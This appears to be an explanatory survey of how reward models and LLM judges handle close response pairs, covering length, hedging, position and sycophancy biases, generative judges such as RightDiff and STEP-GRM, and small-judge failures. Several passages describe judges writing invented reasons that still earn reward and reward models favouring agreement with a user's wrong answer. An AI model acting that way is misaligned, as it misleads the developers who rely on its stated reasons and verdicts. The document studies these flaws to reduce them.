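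Predicting human votes can also conflict with picking the correct answer. Arena users tend to choose the more structured response, so a reward model that predicts their votes well has to give structure some weight. That weight does no harm when two answers are equally correct, but it favours the wrong answer on a hard RM-Bench pair, where the wrong answer is the more structured one.

LMArena's benchmark post, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, distinguishes a reward model's accuracy on individual choices from the rank correlation between its ranking of language models and people's ranking. LMArena suggests that accuracy may matter more for training, where the reward model has to order individual responses, and rank correlation more for comparing models. A reward model that is only slightly better than chance on close pairs could still rank language models well, because its random errors average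 out over thousands of pairs, though a consistent preference for long answers would not.

None of these tests measures a small quality gap well. The correctness pairs have a clear gap, the correct answers in Ties are meant to have none, and a single Arena vote can't show whether a preference is slight. For the egg pair, a developer would need to collect many votes on the same two answers, then check whether the reward difference matches the logarithm of the odds in those votes. Padmakumar and colleagues came slightly closer to this by asking people to estimate vote shares for 150 pairs.

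### Whether better scores lead to better policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to yield worse policies after training. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that trained policies' performance had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

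Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each to pick the best of 16 responses. The quality of the picks correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, every reasonably good one gave a similar result, even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some reward models with high scores did much worse, usually because they had started from a different language model than the policy had. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out a poor reward model, but shouldn't expect a few extra points to produce a better policy.

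### Why style and wording affect the score

A conventional reward model combines everything it has learned about a response into a single score. If length and formatting predict the labels, training makes the score depend on them, particularly in pairs where the model can't identify the correct answer.

Suppose raters choose the longer response in 60 per cent of pairs and the reward model can't detect any errors. Its loss is lowest when it scores the longer response higher by log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If the model then learns to detect an error but subtracts only 0.2 for it, it will still score a longer response with the error above a shorter one without it. Raters who miss errors in confident answers add to this bias, because their labels train the model to score those answers higher.

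Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for these effects. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one is from Malik and colleagues, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small network.

To test for length bias, they had a Llama model answer school mathematics problems and collected a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a longer version of the correct answer (477). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is long or short. DeBERTa strongly favoured the long correct answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the two were similar in length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

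Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty on long solutions to efforts to remove the old length bias from the training data. But the same Skywork model that penalised long solutions in their test does better on easy RM-Bench pairs, where the correct response is more elaborate, than on hard ones. The long mathematics answers in their test mostly add words to a complete solution, while RM-Bench's detailed answers contain information that the short ones leave out. A given reward model's length bias may therefore vary in size, and even in direction, from one test to another.

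Hedging had a larger effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer but not the wrong one lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. HH-RLHF's raters disliked expressions of uncertainty too, so reward models may have learned this from people.

The reward model's results varied by between 2 and 28 per cent depending on where the correct option appeared in the list, even though the options, and so their quality, stayed the same.

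Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference for the writing of particular language models. They measured how likely each of ten language models was to write a given response, and subtracted what the others would give it. With $s_m(y)$ for model $m$'s log probability of response $y$ divided by the length of the response in bytes, the measure is

$$\Delta s_m(y) = s_m(y) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y).$$

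A high value means that the response is unusually typical of model $m$. Across 4,800 responses, the average correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but for some language models the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative.

Judging by the squares of these correlations, a model's style accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of rewards on average, and between 4 and 16 per cent in the stronger cases. Part of this effect may be legitimate, because a response typical of a good model may also be good. If it is a bias, it matters most in close pairs, where little else separates the scores. It could also help explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies when the reward model and the policy had the same origin.

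### Subtracting a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues corrected the simpler biases without retraining the reward models. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as long and short correct answers to the same question.
2. Record the list of numbers, $h$, that represents each response inside the reward model just before it gives a score. Subtract the average for the short answers from the average for the long ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, that stands for length.
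3. When the model scores a new response, remove the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and 1 removes that part completely. If the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of these numbers, $r = w \cdot h$, the corrected score is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

Here $p \cdot h$ is how strongly the response shows the feature, and $w \cdot p$ is how much the reward model's score changes per unit of that feature. Suppose $w \cdot p$ is 0.1, and $p \cdot h$ is 8 for a long answer and 2 for a short one. With $\alpha$ at 1, the correction subtracts 0.8 from the long answer's score and 0.2 from the short one's, which removes an advantage of 0.6 for the long answer. If the reward model penalises length instead, $w \cdot p$ is negative and the correction raises the long answer's relative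 score.

The correction can't reveal an error that the reward model didn't detect. If the direction for length also carries information about quality, for example because complete answers tend to be long, the correction removes that information too.

In the mathematics test, the correction closed much of the gap between long and short correct answers. When the reward models then chose the best of 64 new solutions to each problem, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Length bias was evidently not the main reason these reward models picked wrong solutions.

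After the hedging correction, a reward model still scored the direct version higher when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, but it now scored the hedged version higher when it had ranked them wrongly. The scores seem to contain some information about how reliable the model's rankings are, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden.

The corrections had little effect on average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 70.1 per cent before correction, 69.3 after the length correction and 70.1 after the hedging correction. The researchers conclude that the corrections don't significantly reduce accuracy, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the benchmark. The measured loss of at most 0.8 points is better evidence than the test that the corrections do little harm to accuracy.

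A developer also has to adjust the correction to each reward model. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and measured whether reward models favoured high confidence when the answer was correct. A full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A half-strength correction left the second model's correlation about the same. The full correction apparently removed information that was already useful to that model.

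The method did not work for some biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models favoured agreement with the user in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without making the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They class the preference for particular models' writing as similarly complex, because it is hard to separate from the content of the response.

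### Missed errors, misleading style and unstable verdicts

A reward model can choose the wrong response for different reasons, and a developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. If the model scores a wrong answer above a correct one in the same style, it has failed to detect the error or given it too little weight. If it ranks that pair correctly but fails when the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting, style is outweighing the error. If its ranking changes when someone rewords a response without changing the content or style, the score depends too much on the exact wording.

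Fixing missed errors requires labels based on better information. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, human annotators could use search engines and other language models, and had to search when a pair depended on a fact. A language model also wrote them a guideline for each pair on what a good response should contain. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the developers chose further pairs that resembled those the reward model had judged wrongly.

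Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of annotating, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average score after training |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| The same, with guidelines and tools for checking | 74.2 |

The largest gain came with the tools. We would expect this if annotators often miss errors they can't check, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, although the benchmark average covers more than factual errors. Having language models label the pairs without human examples raised the score by only 0.1. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the small starting set.

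Careful checking takes time and money, and on close pairs it may also hide disagreement between people. Guidelines make annotators more consistent, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines may also suppress minority preferences. If a guideline says that a refusal should express regret, annotators will agree on which dinner refusal is better, and the reward model will learn a difference that many people wouldn't recognise.

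A reward model can still miss errors when it scores correctness separately. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, as the raters of HelpSteer2 did. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted its scores for RM-Bench and found that correct and wrong responses separated clearly only in the safety part. In mathematics and code, their scores largely overlapped. A separate correctness score can prevent length from affecting it only if the reward model can distinguish correct responses from wrong ones.

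To correct for misleading style, a developer can use the subtraction method, which takes little compute and few labelled examples, or balance the training pairs so that the preferred response is sometimes the shorter one. Both approaches can overcorrect, as the newer models' bias against long solutions shows, so the developer has to test for bias in both directions. The overall correlation between length and reward isn't enough for this test. For one Skywork model on RewardBench 2, the length correction raised that correlation from 0.27 to 0.31 because it removed a penalty on long answers.

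Rewording is most likely to reverse a reward model's verdict when the reward difference is small. Suppose each rewording changes a response's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both responses are reworded, a reward difference of 0.3 will change sign about 2 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.1 about 24 per cent, and the difference of 0.01 in the Schrödinger's cat example about 47 per cent. Malik and colleagues mention a benchmark for this problem, ReWordBench, which alters pairs from the original RewardBench with typing errors and paraphrases.

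One remedy would be to score several paraphrases of each response and average the scores. Under the same assumptions, averaging over nine paraphrases would reduce wrong verdicts at a difference of 0.1 from 24 to about 2 per cent, but scoring would take roughly nine times as much compute. At a difference of 0.01, wrong verdicts would fall only from 47 to 42 per cent. Averaging can't remove a bias that affects every paraphrase, and the model that writes the paraphrases may add or remove the error that separates the two responses.

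## Do judges that write out their reasoning see finer differences?

When a conventional reward model scores one answer 4.48 and another 4.47, a developer can't tell from the scores whether it detected the wrong word in the second. A generative reward model writes an assessment before its verdict, so the developer can at least read which differences it lists. Writing the assessment might also improve the verdict. Once the model has written that A has "earth" where B has "live", it can use that note in everything it writes afterwards, instead of having to find and weigh the difference in one pass.

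But the assessment may not be the reason for the verdict. The model may favor the longer response from the start and then write criteria that it happens to meet. The usual training doesn't prevent this. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, and reinforcement learning gives the full reward to each one that ends by naming the response the rater chose, even if the reasons in it are invented.

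Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured how training a judge on the verdict alone affects the reasons it gives. They used held-out pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, whose annotators had also written feedback on the responses. The training raised the share of correct verdicts from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent. But the model also compared the responses on individual criteria, which should lead to the verdict, and where those criteria matched the annotators' own, its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. People can also give reasons that did not produce a choice, as Wu's participants did when they fluently explained choices they had never made.

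### Differences first, criteria second

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, tried to tie the verdict to its reasons by fixing the order of work. Their model, RightDiff, writes one continuous text in four parts:

1. It lists up to six differences, including points in favour of each response, and quotes a few words from both as evidence. It marks a difference *material* if it changes how useful the answer is, for example by changing a conclusion or breaking an instruction. Length, wording and decorative formatting are *immaterial* unless the user asked for a particular length or format, or the content is otherwise identical.
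2. It turns the material differences into two to five rules that a reader could check, plus at most two looser principles. Each rule cites the difference it came from and the words in the request that call for it. It also has a place on a fixed ladder of priorities, which starts with factual accuracy, then following instructions, then completeness, then clarity.
3. It compares the responses on each rule and writes A, B or tie.
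4. It weighs these results, without simply counting them, and names A or B. It can't declare an overall tie.

Suppose a user writes, "How do I keep cut basil fresh? One sentence, please." Response A is "Stand the stems in a glass of water." Response B puts the same sentence under the bold heading "Storing basil" and adds, "Keep the glass out of the fridge, because cold turns the leaves black."

RightDiff should list three differences. Two are material: B exceeds the user's one-sentence limit, and B warns against the fridge, which helps to keep the basil fresh. The bold heading is immaterial. The material differences become rules that the answer is one sentence long and that it covers where to keep the basil. A does better on the first rule and B on the second. Following instructions ranks above completeness on the ladder, so the final verdict is probably A.

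Each step is easy to check, but the verdict is still debatable, because many people would accept an extra sentence that saves their basil. The steps turn a vague preference into a clear question about how much a sentence limit matters compared with a useful warning, and the researchers' ladder determines the answer. When neither response has a serious failing, the ladder may affect the verdict more than the search for differences does.

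The kettle answers are a borderline case for the definition of "material". Differences in wording don't count, but a confusing order of steps makes an answer less useful, so the model could reasonably mark the difference as material or not. The two dinner refusals are a bigger problem. If every rule ties, RightDiff's instructions require it to decide on some lower-priority consideration and name the one it used, which in effect means inventing a reason when two responses are equally good.

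### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote RightDiff's training examples, with a separate prompt for each part. The prompt for writing rules included the request and the list of differences but not the responses, so the larger model couldn't tailor rules to a response it already favoured. The researchers discarded examples with inaccurate quotations or verdicts that contradicted the dataset's label. They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

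The reward for an assessment is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}, \qquad R_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}.$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The *reference evidence* consists of the $K$ material differences and rules from the larger model's assessment of the same pair. Another language model, the MetaJudge, matches claim $i$ in the new assessment with reference item $j$ and gives the match a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1.

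Several details close off ways of earning the reward without finding the right differences:

- Each claim can match only one reference item. Otherwise a vague claim, such as that B is less helpful, could match all of them.
- Only the first $K$ claims count, so the model gains nothing by listing dozens of differences in the hope that some match.
- Dividing by $K$ lowers the reward for every reference item the assessment misses.
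- The MetaJudge also reads the two responses and gives no credit for a claim that is false.
- Multiplying the two parts means that a wrong verdict earns nothing, however sensible the commentary.

The table shows three possible assessments of the basil pair, with invented match scores, if the rater chose A.

| Reason given | Verdict | Match with reference | Reward for the verdict alone | RightDiff's reward |
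| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B breaks the sentence limit, which outweighs its useful warning | A | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| A looks cleaner | A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B's warning outweighs the broken sentence limit | B | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The training algorithm compares each assessment's reward with the average for the same pair. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the algorithm makes both assessments in favour of A more likely, to the same extent. With RightDiff's reward, the average is 0.32. The assessment that only praises A's looks receives less than that, so it becomes less likely even though its verdict is correct.

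The assessment in favour of B gets no reward, although its reasoning is as good as that of the best assessment. That is fair if B really is worse. But if raters would split 55 to 45, the label is little better than a coin toss, and the reward trains the model to defend whichever response the label happens to favour. Discarding examples that contradict the label has the same effect, because the remaining examples give firm reasons for choices that another rater would often have reversed. RightDiff's safeguards protect against reasons that don't match the reference, but not against a reference that justifies the label even when the label is arbitrary.

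### How good the results are

Chen, Huang and colleagues say RightDiff is better than all open reward models and leading proprietary judges. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the models they tested. ArmoRM is a conventional reward model, while JudgeLRM and RM-R1 are generative reward models trained to reason before judging.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, mathematics |
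| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RightDiff, 8B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLRM, 8B | 82.2 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 86.4 |
| RM-R1, from a chat model, 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model, 7B | 80.1 | 72.4 | 64.0 | 83.9 |

Against these competitors, the claim holds on RM-Bench and on the average of the two benchmarks, but not on RewardBench, where GPT-4o and several conventional reward models outscore RightDiff. Both proprietary judges date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how RightDiff would fare against current ones. The lead on RM-Bench's chat pairs is the most relevant result for subtle errors, but that part has only 129 prompts, so the standard error could be nearly four points.

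The biggest omission is Skywork-Reward-V2, the series of conventional reward models that leads RM-Bench without writing out any reasoning. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports RM-Bench scores of 82.6 per cent for the version built on Qwen3-8B, the same model that RightDiff started from, and 92.8 per cent for the version built on Llama.

The experiments on RightDiff's components are more informative. In the next table, a *spurious* verdict is a correct one that the model reached without evidence matching the reference.

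| Training of the 8B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious verdicts | Differences listed per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Then verdict and match, added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| Then RightDiff's reward, without the limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
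| Then RightDiff's reward, without one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Then RightDiff's full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding the verdict alone improved the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench. A model that had learned to judge by length and layout would show this pattern, because RM-Bench's hard pairs give the wrong answer the better style. The fall in spurious verdicts is less impressive, since the reward trains the model to match the same kind of evidence that the measure uses. The smaller gaps in RM-Bench accuracy are also weak evidence for individual safeguards. With 1,327 prompts, a score has a standard error of up to about 1.2 points, although the differences between versions are more precise than that because every version was tested on the same pairs.

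Chen, Huang and colleagues also checked the model's reasons against HelpSteer3. When trained on examples alone, the model recovered 68.3 per cent of the main reasons in the reference, and its verdicts were 74.5 per cent accurate. The full reward raised these figures to 79.6 and 77.7 per cent. Rewarding only the verdict cut the share of reasons recovered to 54.1 per cent, but accuracy was 75.1 per cent, so a model can miss many more of the main reasons without its verdicts becoming less accurate.

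The check is only an indirect comparison with human judgment, because Qwen3.7-Max produced the reference evidence. RightDiff, the model that wrote its examples, and the MetaJudge are also Qwen models, so some of the agreement may reflect habits they share. The test also used only pairs on which the human annotators agreed, so it provides little evidence about which criteria people use when a pair is close.

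### Checking one criterion at a time

Chen, Zhao and colleagues propose STEP-GRM, which supervises the individual comparisons within a reward model's assessment. A second model, the *probe*, reads the two responses and one criterion, and answers A, B or tie. It doesn't see the rest of the rubric or the final verdict. During training, the reward model earns credit for each criterion on which it agrees with the probe. If it favours A overall and so awards A every criterion, it loses credit wherever the probe answers B or tie.

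The researchers also help the model choose its criteria. During training, they calculate how likely each word of its assessment would be if the prompt included a good reference rubric, and reinforce the words that the rubric makes more likely. The model judges new pairs without the reference rubric or the probe.

Removing the reference rubrics lowered the measure of how well the model's criteria match the annotators' from 35.3 to 28.8, and removing the probe lowered accuracy on matched criteria from 65.8 to 56.5 per cent. The full method still gets about a third of the comparisons on matched criteria wrong, although 76.7 per cent of its final verdicts are right. A developer who reads its assessments to learn why one response won should expect some of the stated reasons to be false.

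STEP-GRM's 8B model scores 87.2 on RewardBench and 75.7 on RM-Bench, almost the same as RightDiff, whose training pairs came from the same sources. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that allowing ties on individual criteria keeps the model from reporting differences that don't exist. This makes sense, but removing the tie option lowered the 4B model's average score only from 79.7 to 79.4, which is too small a drop to support the argument.

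### A rubric for each pair, without training the judge

Jia and colleagues get a pair-specific rubric from an ordinary language model by prompting alone. Their prompt contains a *meta-rubric*, general guidance on how to write criteria and which failures matter most. The judge lists the differences between the responses, writes criteria with weights $w_k$, and compares the responses on each with a score $v_k$ from −2 to 2. A program then calculates the overall preference:

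$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For the basil pair, suppose the sentence limit has weight 3 and a score of 1 (favouring A), while the storage advice has weight 2 and a score of −1 (favouring B). The result is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, a slight preference for A. Equal weights would give 0. Unlike RightDiff's forced choice, this result shows that the pair is close, and the calculation shows how much the verdict depends on the weights.

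The next table shows the results of removing parts of the system, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The last column gives results on the Chinese part of the human votes in PPE.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Sees both responses but doesn't list differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Writes the rubric from the request alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Uses the original meta-rubric | 85.4 | 74.6 |

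Listing the differences helps, by a little under two points. Letting the judge see the responses before it chooses criteria helps more, and so does improving the meta-rubric. The researchers improved it with an automated search that tested each revision on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, so human preferences shaped the judge's instructions even though the judge had no special training. For PPE, they also adapted the meta-rubric with preference data of the same kind and marked obvious label errors after consulting several language models, which may have favoured a language model judge.

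With an untrained Qwen3-8B as judge, the system scores 92.4 on RM-Bench, 16 points more than RightDiff, which was trained from the same model. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the two groups judged every pair in both orders but treated contradictory verdicts differently. Chen, Huang and colleagues averaged the accuracy over both orders, so a pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half right. Jia and colleagues label such a pair "Same", as happened with 15.1 per cent of RM-Bench pairs for this judge. They can't have counted these pairs as errors, because the score could then be at most 84.9. If they left them out, counting them as half right would lower 92.4 to about 86, still ten points above RightDiff. Training a model to write reasons may therefore achieve less than giving an untrained one better instructions.

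### When the order decides

Both groups swap the order of the responses because LLM judges often change their verdict when the order changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described an early case in which GPT-4 reversed its preference after two answers were swapped. Most judges in that study favoured whichever response came first. They always declared a tie between two identical answers, but recognising the same text twice is much easier than recognising that two different dinner refusals are equally good.

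Later judges differ in which position they favour as well as in how strongly they favour it. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of the summaries in pairs from SummEval and examined the pairs where the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, and favoured the second position in 68 and the first in 38. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 to 27. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will favour the same position on different tasks.

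A simple model shows why we might expect more reversals on close pairs. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds a bonus of 1 to the score of whichever response comes first. The table shows how often its verdicts in the two orders would contradict each other, with and without this bonus. Some contradictions would occur even without it because the judge's choices are partly random.

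| Score difference between the responses | Contradictions with the bonus | Contradictions without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 21% |
| 4 | 5% | 4% |

The same bias affects many more verdicts when the responses are close. The last column also needs careful reading, because an unbiased judge that is unsure will contradict itself too. Only a consistent lean towards one position, like Claude Haiku 4.5's, is a sign of position bias.

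Position bias is often linked to small differences in quality, but the direct evidence is limited. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small, and credits the finding to a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues. Jia and colleagues provide indirect support. Their strongest judge labelled 7.4 per cent of RM-Bench pairs "Same", but 20.1 per cent of PPE pairs, where the reference label comes from a user's vote rather than a known error. When they used the system to train a policy, the share of pairs labelled "Same" rose from about 30 to 45 per cent in the first 70 steps. They attribute the high rate in training to the policy's responses being more alike than those in a benchmark. Responses from one policy are probably closer in quality as well as in wording.

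*Distill, Debate, Discover* allows a rough check with newer judges. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of research proposals from four systems on five dimensions, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows the share of 600 pairs on which the verdict was the same in both orders, and the gap in Elo points between the highest- and lowest-rated systems. Elo is a rating scale, calculated here from the same verdicts.

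| Dimension | GPT-5.6 Sol: same verdict | GPT-5.6 Sol: rating range | Claude Opus 4.8: same verdict | Claude Opus 4.8: rating range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 89.5% | 638 | 88.2% | 821 |
| Expected effectiveness | 90.5% | 818 | 86.0% | 836 |
| Clarity | 91.2% | 643 | 74.2% | 517 |
| Significance | 83.2% | 338 | 73.3% | 471 |
| Feasibility | 92.2% | 457 | 82.3% | 423 |

These results are for proposals that drew on papers from an online search. In a second setting, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict in 72.3 per cent of pairs for significance and 76.0 per cent for clarity. Both judges were least consistent about significance, where the systems' ratings were fairly close together. Claude was much less consistent about clarity than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose clarity ratings were further apart. Feasibility doesn't fit this pattern of lower consistency where ratings are closer. The check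 is also partly circular, because contradictory verdicts pull ratings together. Counting reversals on pairs that many people have voted on would avoid this problem, because the vote shares would measure closeness independently of the judge.

### Using the whole distribution

A single verdict throws away information that the judge has already calculated. When an LLM judge gives a score from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and most programs keep only the likeliest. Suppose a judge scores the two kettle answers with these probabilities:

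| Score | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Likeliest score | 4 | 4 |
| Average score | 4.25 | 3.90 |

The most likely scores are tied, but the averages differ by 0.35. Similarly, when many raters use a coarse scale, their average can reveal a difference smaller than one point. With one judge, however, the spread comes from a single model, and averaging preserves its biases. If the judge slightly favors longer answers, that bias will show up in the average as precisely as a real difference in quality.

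Probabilities also help to interpret contradictory verdicts. Suppose a judge picks response A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. Its most likely verdict changes with the order, so Jia and colleagues' rule would label the pair "Same". But the average probability is 0.625, a moderate preference for A. If the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.20, the average would be 0.50 and the label "Same" would be right.

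Written reasoning makes these probabilities harder to use. After a judge writes a paragraph arguing for A, the next token is almost certain to be "A", even if the choice was close beforehand. To estimate how close it was, a developer would have to sample several assessments and count their verdicts, which multiplies the computation needed. Chen, Huang and colleagues did this with eight assessments per pair to find suitable training data.

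*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judgments of the same pair of responses in both orders, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the average squared difference between the two judgments, even when it increased the plain average difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so judges that wrote out their reasoning more often gave very different judgments when the order changed. Reasoning had the opposite effect when a judge ranked several responses at once. Judges that went straight to the full ranking were the most sensitive to order, and those that took an intermediate step were the least.

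### What longer reasoning adds

The two versions of RM-R1 suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. One started from an ordinary chat model and the other from a model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The second scored 17 points higher on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs but nearly three points lower on its chat pairs. JudgeLRM shows the same split more strongly, scoring 86.4 per cent on mathematics and 54.2 per cent on chat, where guessing would score 50. RM-R1's two starting models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between the versions.

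A judge can often find a mathematical error by solving the problem again, and more steps give it more chances to do so. But if it doesn't know whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement, writing a longer assessment won't tell it. RightDiff's lower score in mathematics may partly come from its design, since the instructions for its training examples forbid the larger model to work out the answer itself. Chen, Huang and colleagues also turned off the base model's reasoning mode when they tested it.

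Skywork-Reward-V2 can detect subtle errors without writing anything. According to Jia and colleagues, it was trained on 26 million preference pairs, and RightDiff on 55,000. Written reasoning may therefore make up for a shortage of labels, although RightDiff was also trained on detailed assessments from a model about 50 times its size. For pairs like the egg answers, where neither response contains an error, these benchmarks don't show whether more reasoning improves the choice or only the argument for it.

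### Agreement with people

*Distill, Debate, Discover* also compared its LLM judges with two human researchers, who ranked proposals on ten topics. The table gives the results for 150 comparisons. Exact agreement includes cases where both declared a tie.

| Who is compared | Exact agreement | 95% confidence interval | Opposite verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two people | 44.0% | 30.0–58.0 | 10.0% |
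| People and GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.7% | 55.7–70.0 | 10.0% |
| People and Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0% | 55.3–74.3 | 7.3% |
| The two LLM judges | 82.0% | 78.7–84.7 | 6.7% |

The disagreements over ties described earlier come mostly from one researcher's reluctance to name a winner. This researcher declared ties in 30 to 83 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dimension, while the other researcher and both LLM judges did so in at most 17 per cent. On clarity, the two researchers gave the same verdict only 20 per cent of the time but never preferred opposite proposals. When an LLM judge names a winner where this researcher saw a tie, it may have found a small difference or named a winner without one. Agreement rates can't show which, so they don't establish that LLM judges see differences more reliably than people do.

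The two LLM judges may also agree because they share biases. A preference for length is not an obvious one, since the longer proposal won fewer than half of the decided comparisons on every dimension. Their agreement is also less reliable than the 82 per cent figure suggests. Across all 100 topics, they gave the same verdict on clarity only about 70 per cent of the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-5.6 Sol found the new system's proposals clearer than its closest competitor's in 77 per cent of online comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 34 per cent. They differed this much even though both had the same definition of clarity and wrote a reason for every verdict.

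## Where do small models fail to make these distinctions?

Large language models are expensive to run on millions of comparisons, and some developers can't send their users' text to another company. Many developers therefore use small models, which can run on a single graphics card, to judge responses. "Small" usually means fewer than about 10 billion *parameters*, the numbers a network learns in training, although some studies set the limit at 14 billion.

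A developer can prompt a small model as an LLM judge or train it on preference pairs as a reward model. The prompted judge relies on its existing training, and its choice can change with the order of the responses. A conventional reward model doesn't have this problem because it scores each response separately.

### Errors that a small judge doesn't recognise

To choose between the two answers about the wire, a judge has to know which colour goes to earth. Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBoard*, tested whether judges have the knowledge they need. They showed each judge a question and another model's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, without providing a correct answer for comparison. About half of the answers to the mathematics problems were wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that Qwen3 models of different sizes rejected.

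| Parameters | Algebra | Number theory | Counting and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 15 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 billion | 28 | 49 | 54 |
| 8 billion | 13 | 24 | 36 |
| 14 billion | 34 | 37 | 51 |
| 32 billion | 52 | 78 | 78 |

The smallest model accepted nearly every answer. It still judged 52 per cent of the algebra answers correctly, because about half of them were right. Llama-3.1-8B had the same accuracy and rejected only 5 per cent of the wrong answers. If a developer used either model to grade the two responses in a pair separately, both would usually pass, even if one was wrong.

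Larger models generally rejected more wrong answers, but the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one, so parameter count is an unreliable guide when choosing between small judges. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model reason at length raised the share of wrong answers it rejected in number theory from 24 to 41 per cent, but didn't help in counting and probability. Bi and colleagues found that models that solved problems better also tended to judge answers better.

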